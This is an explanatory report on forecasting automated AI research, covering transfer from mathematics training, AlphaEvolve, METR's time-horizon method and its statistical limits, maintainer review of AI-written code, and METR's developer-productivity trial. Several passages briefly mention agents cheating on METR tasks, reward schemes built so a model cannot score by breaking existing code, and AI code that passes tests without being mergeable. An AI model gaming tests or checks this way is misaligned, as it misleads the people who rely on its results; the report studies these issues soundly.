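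M2A combines the two models without further training. Both started from the same base model, so subtracting the base model's weights from the reasoning model's gives the change made by reasoning training, ΔW. Simply adding ΔW to the agent's weights gives unreliable results. Other merging methods fixed between 22.0% and 47.6% of the problems, and the better ones roughly halved the number of actions.

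Wang and colleagues therefore recorded the agent's internal activity around the moments when it switches between thinking and acting. They then removed the part of the update that would disturb that activity:

ΔW′ = ΔW(I − QQᵀ)

Here *I* is the identity matrix, and the columns of *Q* are perpendicular unit vectors that span the recorded activity. For any activity *h* in that span, QQᵀh = h, so ΔW′h = 0 and the update does not change the output for *h*. Wang and colleagues also adjusted the strength of the update in each layer and left out layers where the two models had changed in very different directions.

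The merged agent searched more before its first edit (25.3 searches instead of 19.5) and made fewer edits in total (16.7 instead of 20.1). So mathematical reasoning was useful to a coding agent, adding 7.2 percentage points. But this gain required a method designed to protect the agent's other habits, and the agent had already reached 44% through its own training.

Training on mathematics seems to conflict less with other skills when the model also practices interaction. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics produced most of a model's improvement in general reasoning. Adding games with a reward for each good move raised the average by 1.43 points over a comparable setup without such rewards. The model trained this way also did best of the four tested on two agent benchmarks.

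Training on long tasks can also improve a model's performance on long tasks in a quite different field. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*, Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter model on 363 office tasks, such as working through contracts and spreadsheets. None involved software engineering, yet the model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, rose by 5.8 points. It added fewer lines of code and ran formal tests almost twice as often. Ritchie and colleagues think it got better at keeping track of its goals and checking its work, though they call the link to long tasks a hypothesis. They work for Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in such results.

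### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that won olympiad medals, and there are reasons to expect both more and less transfer in frontier models. Ren and colleagues found that stronger models gained more from the same data. After training on mathematics, their 14-billion-parameter model gained 17.6 points in coding, while their 8-billion-parameter model gained only 1.9. Models weaker than these tended to copy the length of the solutions without getting better at reasoning. If this trend continues, each new set of mathematics problems should improve a frontier model's general skills more than a smaller model's.

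Frontier models, however, already reason at length and check their steps, and much of LIMO's improvement came from learning to do this. Another thousand olympiad problems may therefore improve a frontier model's coding less than the first thousand improved a small model's.

Transfer also depends on the kind of problem. *From Pixels to Digital Agents* (2026), a survey of training environments, reports strong transfer from mathematics, code and science, and attributes it to how much of each the models saw in pre-training. Training on abstract logic, which is rarer in pre-training data, helped little with other skills. Training only on very hard problems could lower scores on simple coding tasks. Research code is common in pre-training data, but explanations of why a laboratory chose one experiment over another probably aren't.

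Leading developers train on many kinds of tasks at once, so we can't isolate the effect of mathematics from their released models. The small-model results suggest that skills learned from mathematics do transfer, most strongly to self-contained reasoning, but not enough to make a model a capable agent. A forecast of automated research that relied on this transfer alone would be poorly supported.

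### The same method with new tasks

Method transfer has much better support. OpenAI has repeatedly claimed that its contest results came from general methods. In September 2025, its system solved all 12 problems under the conditions of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the leading contest for university teams, while the best human team solved 11. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad said, in a statement reproduced in Willison (2025), that the company had used several general-purpose reasoning models and trained none of them specifically for the ICPC. GPT-5, then OpenAI's public model, solved 11 problems, and an experimental model solved the last on the ninth submission. The models could run their code but had no internet access. In July, OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had made the same claim about the company's olympiad model, writing in a post that Willison quotes that it was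 not "an IMO-specific model".

Google DeepMind also did well at the ICPC, and OpenAI did well in other programming contests. An advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved 10 of the 12 ICPC problems, including one that no human team solved, as The Decoder reports. Only four of the 139 teams won gold medals, according to Google DeepMind (2025). At the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, an OpenAI system placed sixth against 330 humans. The Decoder notes that OpenAI had risen from the 49th percentile to the 98th in a year, and that in 2026 its system beat every human in a contest run by AtCoder, a competitive programming site.

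The claim of generality is plausible but narrower than it may sound. A company can avoid training a model for a particular contest and still train it on many programming problems. Contest programming is also almost as easy to check as mathematics, because a program either passes the judge's tests or fails. The results show that one approach works in two fields with exact rules, but not that it works for choosing an experiment.

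OpenAI's Ahmed El-Kishky seems to see the contests in much the same way. In an interview described in *How OpenAI Trained for Its Big Coding Victory* (Crouse, 2025), he called reinforcement learning the breakthrough but said the contests were only a way to measure progress. The company aimed to build agents that could work alone for days, weeks or months.

Applying the method to longer tasks requires more complicated rewards. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, also from Surge AI, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) trained Kimi K2.7 Code, an open model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 expert-written coding tasks. An all-or-nothing reward is often useless on hard tasks, because a model learns nothing when all its attempts score the same. A model that succeeds once in ten tries on average will fail every attempt in 43% of groups of eight, and one that succeeds once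 in 20 will do so in 66%.

Mehta and colleagues therefore gave partial credit. An attempt that passed 3 of 12 checks on the new feature earned 0.25. But an attempt that broke anything that had worked before earned zero, even if it passed all 12, so the model couldn't gain points by damaging existing code.

The trained model improved on all six outside benchmarks, by between 4.7 and 20 points. On one, which asks for complete systems that take many hours to build, its success rate rose from one in 20 to five in 20. Before training, the model had often come close, and on one benchmark its typical failed attempt passed 86% of the required tests. Mehta and colleagues conclude that it mostly learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new facts about programming.

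This is encouraging for developers who want to automate research, because 1,700 tasks is a small number for a company with billions to spend. But experts had to write every task and its hidden checks. Using the method in a new field takes the same kind of work, and is possible only if experts can write the checks.

### A search that sped up AI training

AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, is a case of automatic checks speeding up AI research itself. It uses checks to search for better code, without having to train a new model for each problem. The search runs in a loop:

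1. Language models propose changes to an existing program.
2. An automatic evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
3. An evolutionary algorithm picks promising versions to combine and change further.
4. The models use the scores to propose the next round.

Google DeepMind (2025) reports that AlphaEvolve sped up a kernel used to train Gemini by 23%, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. A kernel is a small program that performs a basic operation on a chip, and AlphaEvolve improved this one by finding a faster way to multiply large matrices. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, another basic part of language models, by up to 32.5%. Optimizing a kernel took experts weeks before AlphaEvolve, and took days of automated experiments with it. AlphaEvolve also found a better way to schedule tasks, which, according to Google Cloud, continuously recovers an average of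 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide.

AlphaEvolve's 23% kernel speedup shortened training by only 1%, which shows how bottlenecks limit progress. Running 1.23 times as fast cuts the kernel's time by about 19%, so if that saves 1% of the total, the kernel had accounted for only about a twentieth of training time. Eliminating that time entirely would have saved little more than 5%. To speed up training much further, AlphaEvolve would have to improve many other parts as well.

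Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that Google has since used more of AlphaEvolve's algorithms across its infrastructure. Such savings are valuable to a company that spends billions on computing. They also come from the part of AI research that most resembles a contest problem, because a kernel has to give the right output and its speed can be measured against other versions.

### Why scores rise together

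A model that does well in mathematics usually does well in other fields too. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how the same models ranked on 15 benchmarks, using a correlation where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. The median correlation was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same field, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for two in different fields. These correlations alone don't show that skill in mathematics spreads to other fields.

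But a correlation like this can arise without transfer. Three generations of a model might score 20, 50 and 80 in mathematics and 10, 40 and 70 in coding because the developer trained each one on more mathematics and, separately, on more code. Training the newest model further on mathematics alone could then raise its mathematics score to 90 while its coding score stayed at 70 or fell. Comparing finished models can't reveal this, but the experiments on small models can, because they change the training and hold the rest fixed. Epoch AI itself warns that benchmarks covering a long period will show higher correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

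Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives a more detailed analysis and finds one strong common factor and a hint of a second. It uses principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of benchmark scores that explains the most variation between models, which is about half of the total. The weights are all positive and fairly similar, for example 0.30 for graduate-level science, 0.28 for contest mathematics and 0.23 for SWE-Bench Verified, so the sum works as a measure of general capability.

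The second component separates models that are equally capable overall. It gives positive weight to agent benchmarks, such as office work (0.42) and computer use (0.35), and negative weight to video understanding (−0.35) and the hardest level of FrontierMath (−0.26), a benchmark of very difficult mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness". GPT-5 was among the five lowest.

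This component was only borderline significant, and many scores were missing. Epoch AI filled the gaps with estimates from similar models, which may have made the models look more alike than they are. Its later analysis, *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), supports the basic pattern. It found that most generations of Claude were better at software engineering and worse at mathematics than their general level would suggest.

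If skill transferred freely in both directions, it would be hard for one company's models to stay ahead in software while lagging in mathematics. But the gap may be narrowing, since the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 in the same analysis were within one point of their general level. The second component probably reflects what Anthropic chose to work on first rather than a permanent conflict between the two skills.

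Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on unrelated tasks, so improving that ability improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and rise together only because developers pay to improve each one. Epoch AI sees Claude's profile as slight evidence for the contingent world, and developers' heavy spending on specialized training tasks as somewhat stronger evidence. It also suggests testing whether the models with the most general capability do best on a task unlike anything in their training data, but this is difficult because outsiders don't know what those data contain.

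Training on mathematics seems to improve other skills to some extent, since habits such as checking one's work carry over from mathematics and from office tasks. But the less skills transfer, the weaker the evidence an olympiad gold medal provides of a model's ability to do research. If transfer is weak, an AI company could still build an automated researcher, and it has a strong incentive to pay for the training, but it would have to find a way to train research taste directly instead of expecting it to develop from training on mathematics.

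## How long a task an AI agent can finish

Training a model on mathematics doesn't make it a capable agent, so the ability to finish long tasks needs separate measurement. The best-known measure is the time horizon reported by METR, a non-profit research group. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that METR expects it to complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%.

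### From human timings to a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method, which has four steps:

1. Collect tasks that a program can score. The first suite had 170, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Time skilled people on them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task.
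3. Have the agent attempt every task about eight times, and record each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. Fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length, and find where it crosses 50% and 80%.

The shortest tasks take people a few seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four file names. Writing a program that converts data to another format, with the rules inferred only from examples, takes about an hour. The longest take up to 30 hours. The people METR timed averaged about five years of experience and spent more than 2,500 hours on over 800 attempts. For 21 tasks, Kwa and colleagues had no usable timings and relied on researchers' estimates.

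The curve for each agent is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, and the fit chooses *h* and *β*. With natural logarithms, the formula simplifies to

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

When *t* equals *h*, *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. A larger *β* means success falls more steeply as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*).

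A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, although people often take it to mean that the agent can run for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page with its latest results, says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Running time by itself shows very little because, as a participant pointed out in a forum thread started by tdko, anyone can make a model work continuously for 30 hours by slowing it down enough. Many short tasks also don't add up to a long one. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work. By the same logic, an olympiad paper is six tasks of about an hour and a half each, not one nine-hour task.

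### GPT-5 on short and long tasks

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, METR estimated its 50% horizon at 137 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 25 minutes. These two figures imply a *β* of about 0.81, which determines the rest of the curve.

A natural assumption is that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. This gives a different curve, in which the chance of success falls exponentially with the task's length. The researcher Toby Ord has noted that a model of this kind follows if longer tasks simply have more steps. With a 50% horizon of 137 minutes, the chance of finishing a task of t minutes is p = (1/2)^(t/137), and the 80% horizon would be 137 × log₂(1.25), or about 44 minutes.

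| Length of task for a person | Success on METR's curve | Success with a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 95% |
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

On METR's curve, GPT-5 failed more short tasks than a constant failure rate would predict, but it also completed more long ones. The most likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ greatly in how hard they are for an agent. METR reports that among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of these tasks, even six attempts per task would all have the same outcome on only about 3% of them.

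Two statisticians, Nguyen and Fithian, reanalyzed METR's data in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) and found the same pattern across 26 AIs. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were.

An engineer could therefore learn which two-hour tasks GPT-5 can do, hand over only those, and get a success rate far above the 50% that the horizon suggests. But running the agent again would seldom help with the other tasks.

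Part of the gap between the 80% and 50% horizons is an artifact of the logistic curve used to estimate them. Alexander Barry explains in an analysis for METR (2026) that the curve predicts almost perfect results on very short tasks. A few careless failures on those tasks make the curve shallower, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. He tested this on Claude Opus 4.6, a later model with a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, by changing every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell to nine hours.

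The shape of the curve matters less for comparing models. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fitted both an exponential and a logistic curve to models' results on problems that combine mathematics and programming. The two curves ranked the models in much the same order and gave similar horizons.

Neither figure describes dependable work, which is the more serious limit for automating research. Thomas Kwa, in a note on the method's limitations for METR (2026), points out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because failures have serious consequences or are hard to detect. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, more than METR's whole suite has ever had, and almost none of them could have a scoring error.

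### The readings from 2025 to mid-2026

METR changed its task suite in January 2026, so some models have two estimates. The table gives 50% time horizons in hours, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | METR's first reading | Original suite | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 0.9 (0.5–1.6) | 1.0 (0.5–1.8) |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1.6 (0.8–2.8) | 2.0 (1.2–3.4) |
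| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 1.8 (0.8–3.9) | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 (1.1–4.7) | 3.6 (2.0–8.0) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 2.0 (1.0–4.2) | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | 4.8 (1.8–21.1) | 5.3 (2.8–12.2) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | – | 12.0 |

In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The last figure includes this correction, but the others predate it.

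Kwa estimates that time horizons grew about sixfold in the nine months after METR's first paper, doubling roughly every three and a half months. From 2019 to early 2025, they had doubled every seven months on average. In November 2025, METR measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, which it judged to be on trend.

This was fast, but *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress. In its scenario, agents in mid-2025 score 85% on SWE-Bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks. By August the best published scores were about 75% and 60%. More importantly, each doubling of the time horizon in the scenario takes less time than the one before. At a steady three and a half months per doubling, the 12 hours of February 2026 would become about 160 hours by March 2027, when the scenario's superhuman coder arrives. That is roughly one working month at a 50% success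 rate, and a coder better than any human would have to handle much longer projects far more reliably.

The 2025 readings can't show whether the horizon's doubling time was getting shorter. On the original suite, the horizon rose by a factor of 2.5 from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 and 2.1 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5. On suite 1.1, the factors are 3.6 and 1.5. Because the second interval was shorter, growth appears to have sped up a little late in the year on the original suite but slowed down a lot on suite 1.1.

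People who judged the trend one measurement at a time had the same trouble. After Sonnet 4.5 measured a shorter time horizon than GPT-5, a participant in tdko's thread concluded that the faster trend some had expected hadn't held up. Another objected that this compared one company's models with another's. Less than three months later, Opus 4.5 had more than twice Sonnet 4.5's horizon.

*How to game the METR plot*, a forum post from December 2025, gives one reason for such swings. That year's leading models had horizons between one and four hours, and the original suite had just 14 tasks of that length, so a developer that happened to train on similar tasks could raise its model's measured horizon considerably. METR accounts for this uncertainty with wide intervals. Kwa writes that he has no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 is 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He is more confident about the long-run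 trend, because a suite that is too easy or too hard shifts every model's measured horizon in the same direction.

Jonas Moss's *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) fitted four plausible growth curves to the data and found that they matched the past equally well but gave very different forecasts. The AI Futures Project's later model depends heavily on which curve is chosen. According to Kwa, changing one parameter, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling becomes, can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050. The project defines that arrival as the point when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs.

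The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian raise a different problem with METR's curve, which assumes that every doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. When they estimated the relationship from the data instead, they found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes but climbs almost steadily elsewhere. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart.

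This weakens the evidence from the GPT-4 generation, whose horizons lay in the flat stretch, more than the evidence from 2025. For the strongest models, Nguyen and Fithian's 50% horizons are close to METR's. Their separate estimates of each AI's overall ability also follow METR's readings almost exactly. The chart therefore seems to track real progress in software skills, even where its units are misleading. The 80% horizons are more doubtful, because GPT-5's 25 minutes falls inside the flat stretch, where a small change in success rate can change the horizon a lot.

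### Why readings above 16 hours became unreliable

By the end of 2025, few tasks in METR's suite were still too hard for the best agents, so METR released suite 1.1 in January 2026. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because their instructions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could cheat on them. The total rose from 170 to 228, and the number of tasks of at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. The extra tasks narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5, whose upper end fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate.

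The new suite also changed the trend. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. As a result, the estimated doubling time since the start of 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131, and for models from 2024 onwards, from 109 days to 89. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum essay, puts growth in the new data at about tenfold per year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Its author expected the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of developers' computing budgets and could no longer grow so quickly. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, so some of the apparent speedup may reflect the choice of tasks.

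The larger suite, 1.1, still has too few long tasks. None takes more than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest. To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon, including many that the agent usually fails. The suite has hardly any tasks longer than 20 hours, so for an agent with a 20-hour horizon, results on much shorter tasks largely determine the estimate.

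Barry tried several reasonable changes to the analysis of Opus 4.6, whose published horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes:

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Leave out the publicly available tasks | 7 hours 11 minutes |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 hours |
| Treat no task as longer than 8 hours | About 10–15% lower |
| Correct for errors in the task lengths | Perhaps 25–40% lower |

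The last change matters because METR's task lengths are rough estimates. Barry found that 80% of the researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four of the true value. Many of the tasks with the longest estimates are therefore probably shorter than estimated, just as many of the top scorers on a noisy exam were lucky. An agent that completes one of these overestimated tasks gets credit for a longer task than it finished.

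The result without public tasks is the most interesting for AI research, because Opus 4.6 owed much of its long horizon to a handful of eight-hour machine-learning tasks from RE-Bench, a benchmark of research engineering. Its predecessor had failed every time on one of these tasks and succeeded 25% of the time on another, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on both. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on these tasks, and METR found no sign that the model had memorized them. The tasks require the agent to improve a measurable score, such as the speed of a program. Opus 4.6 seems to be especially good at such work, and a company that automated its research would have plenty of it.

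On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with the current suite. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October, describe this as the last addition. They also warn that adding longer tasks wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, since there is no reason to expect difficulty to keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. Another flat stretch would make progress look faster than it was, and a steep one would make it look slower.

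### Contest mathematics, software and computer use

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to existing benchmarks from other fields. For most of these, METR relied only on published scores and rough estimates of how long the tasks take people, so the results are less precise than its measurements for software.

| Kind of task | 50% horizon of the best models in the first half of 2025 | Doubling time |
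|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | Within the range of 50 to 200 minutes or more | About 3 months on one contest |
| METR's software tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
| Computer use through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast as software |

In mid-2025, an olympiad problem, at about 90 minutes, was therefore about as long as the software tasks that the best public agents completed half the time. But being dependable on contest problems doesn't seem to make a model equally dependable on software tasks of the same length. OpenAI's experimental olympiad model solved five of six problems, or 83%, while GPT-5, released the month after the olympiad, had an 80% horizon of only about 25 minutes on software. The comparison is imperfect, because the olympiad model was probably stronger at mathematics than GPT-5.

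The human times for contests are also partly guesswork. For AIME, a US contest with 15 questions in 180 minutes, Kwa assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, or about 24 minutes. He then divided each question's time by the chance that a strong contestant answers it correctly. That chance is about 10% for the last question, so its 24 minutes become four hours. A different assumption about who is taking the test would change the horizon considerably.

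Computer use was far behind. According to Epoch AI, people succeed on about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of 112 seconds, while the best systems in early 2025 scored a little over 40%. Models that could solve hard contest problems often failed at tasks that take an office worker two minutes. In the benchmark's own sample of failures, more than 75% involved a mouse click in the wrong place. That weakness may matter little for AI research, because an agent can do most of the work by writing code and typing commands, but it shows that an agent that can finish long tasks in one field may still fail at short ones in another.

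In some fields, how long a task takes people isn't a useful measure of its difficulty. Models answer questions about hour-long videos nearly as well as questions about short ones, because most questions depend on only a few moments of the video. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, a job's price has no clear relationship with whether OpenAI's o1 succeeds at it, and Kwa says he still doesn't know why. The horizon works for METR's own tasks because the time people take on them predicts whether models succeed.

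METR found no field in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, and it treats the similar trends across fields as support for its software result. A critic quoted in Transformer disagrees, arguing that the other benchmarks share the same faults, because many of their human completion times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic and AI companies train heavily for all of them. This is a good reason not to treat those benchmarks as independent confirmation. It casts less doubt on the gaps between fields, because rough timings alone can't explain a gap of 40 to 100 times.

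### Tidy tasks and unfamiliar code

METR's tasks come with clear instructions, are scored automatically and need no contact with other people. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent works. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy tasks. This comparison covers only tasks in METR's suite, not projects that last months, which usually involve colleagues and managers.

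The people METR timed were newcomers to each task, as the agents were. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own code. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The agents succeeded as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. If the same ratio held elsewhere, GPT-5's 137 minutes would correspond to work that takes someone who knows the code 8 to 27 minutes.

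Researchers at an AI company mostly work on code and experiments they already know, so this objection bears directly on automated research. A reported horizon of 12 hours could mean one or two hours of their time. But if horizons double every three and a half months, even a tenfold overestimate would set the forecast back by only about a year, provided the overestimate stays tenfold as tasks get longer.

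*Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* makes the opposite criticism, that METR holds agents to a standard people don't meet. Human contractors also fail more often as tasks get longer. On the two sets of longer tasks in METR's original study, 286 of 558 human attempts succeeded. The post therefore estimates the task length at which an agent's success rate drops below the human rate. It finds that this length doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's measure over the same period.

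METR's data are poorly suited to comparing agents with real people, although the comparison itself is sensible. Its contractors often failed for reasons that don't apply to agents, such as lacking the right expertise or not trying for long enough. Counting these failures makes people look less capable than an AI company's own staff would be, and moves the crossing point earlier.

### Code that passes its tests

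Automatic scoring leaves out much of what makes software usable. METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) tested an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the maintainers' tests, which it couldn't see, 38% of the time. METR then reviewed 15 of its submissions by hand, and none was ready to be added to the project as it stood.

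Only 4 of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation and three had formatting problems. One didn't implement the main function correctly despite passing. METR estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to fix each of the four, or a third of the average time to do a task from scratch. The agent had done useful work, but much less than you would expect from a passing result. The reviewers weren't the projects' maintainers, and they called their estimates very rough.

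A larger study by METR (2026) addressed several of these weaknesses. Four active maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved 68% of those, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. Even after this adjustment, the AI models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with automatic tests, and the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

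The gap may also have been widening, since scores from maintainers rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores. But this result was weakly significant and largely disappeared when METR looked only at the best model of each period. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from September 2025.

METR doesn't conclude from the gap that the models can't write better code. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the problems. In the 2025 study, METR saw agents make partial progress on documentation and testing, and suggested that these skills might be improving as fast as the others from a lower starting point.

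Poor documentation matters little in AI research when a researcher runs an experiment once and throws the code away. A mistake that the tests don't catch can do much more harm, because the experiment still produces a number and the team may spend weeks acting on it. Developers can train agents to avoid such mistakes only if something detects them during training. METR says AI models might be able to judge the qualities that tests miss, but it was still unclear whether their judgments would be good enough to train on.

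## Whether AI tools make developers faster

An AI agent's code can pass its tests and still need half an hour of repairs by a programmer, so using the agent may or may not save time. Researchers call the net effect uplift, the factor by which AI help speeds up a person's or team's work, so 1x means no change. The best-known measurement, published in July 2025, the same month as the olympiad gold medals, was below 1x, meaning that AI help slowed the work down.

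### The trial of early 2025

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports a randomized trial that METR ran with 16 experienced open-source developers. Their projects were large and mature, averaging about 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had contributed to them for an average of five years. METR paid them $150 an hour.

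The trial went as follows:

1. Each developer listed real tasks in their own project, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and split up anything likely to take more than two hours.
2. They forecast how long each task would take with AI and without it.
3. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on the task.
4. They did the work, made any changes that another contributor asked for in review, and reported the total time.

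The developers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any AI tool or none. They mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and ran it with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time.

Earlier studies had often counted lines of code or finished tasks, and AI can raise both without getting more done. METR avoided this by fixing each task before the coin flip and measuring only time. Becker and colleagues then fitted

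log T = α + βA + δ log F + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 if not, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is random error. AI changes the time by a factor of e^β. Including the forecast adjusts for task difficulty, since the AI-allowed tasks happened to be slightly harder. Comparing average times directly gives a 34% increase with AI, but the regression gives 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026).

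A task that took 100 minutes without AI took about 119 minutes with it, an uplift of 0.84x. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine-learning experts 38%.

### Why the developers slowed down

The slowdown is odd because nobody had to use AI. Developers who could tell when it was wasting their time would have stopped using it, and the effect would have been zero at worst. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five:

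| Explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Over-optimism about AI | Developers expected and later remembered a speedup, so they probably used AI too much |
| Familiarity with the code | The slowdown was larger on tasks of a kind the developers knew well |
| Large, complex projects | Developers reported that AI made strange changes in unrelated parts of the code |
| Unreliable output | Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions |
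| Unwritten knowledge | Developers reported that AI lacked context they had never written down |

The study found evidence against six other possible explanations for the slowdown, most of them possible flaws in the experiment. Cheating was rare. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24% when using AI. Measuring time from screen recordings gave a slowdown of 25%, compared with 24% from the developers' own reports on the same tasks.

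The evidence on the other ten was mixed or missing, and one of these, lack of practice with AI tools, matters a lot for how far the result generalizes. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers' results didn't improve over their first 50 hours with it. The one developer who reported more than 50 hours seemed to be about 25% faster with AI, but a second developer later told METR that he had misreported his experience and had also passed 50 hours. Including his tasks reduced the speedup to roughly zero.

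None of these explanations is firmly established, because splitting 246 tasks into subgroups leaves few tasks in each. The evidence for an overall slowdown is stronger, although the lower end of the confidence interval is close to zero.

### How high scores and slow work fit together

An earlier experiment by Peng and colleagues found that AI made developers 56% faster. Participants had to write a very simple web server that passed tests they could see. This task resembles a contest problem because the statement contains everything needed and a program checks the result. The tasks in METR's trial differed in both respects.

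Much of what the developers needed to know was not written down. One explained that the model lacked information about the data the code would have to handle, so it couldn't determine that a particular line had to stay to support older versions. He could have put this in the prompt, but he found that kind of context very hard to convey. Explaining a change can take longer than making it for a developer who already knows where it belongs.

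The projects also had standards that tests don't cover. When METR reviewed an agent's work by hand, it found that code that passes its tests may still lack documentation or tests of its own. The developers in the trial had to fill such gaps themselves. Three-quarters of them read every line the AI wrote, and all of them reported having to modify its code. In labelled screen recordings, they spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. That is about 16 minutes of a two-hour task, not including time spent writing prompts. AI saved them some time coding and searching, but developers with five years' experience on a project have less of that time to save.

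METR compares agents with newcomers to a task when it measures time horizons, so Claude 3.7 Sonnet could have a horizon of about an hour and still be a poor assistant to an expert on short tasks.

Later models still do better on benchmarks than on ordinary work. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even the two that lead its index of general capability.

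### The follow-up and the people who left it

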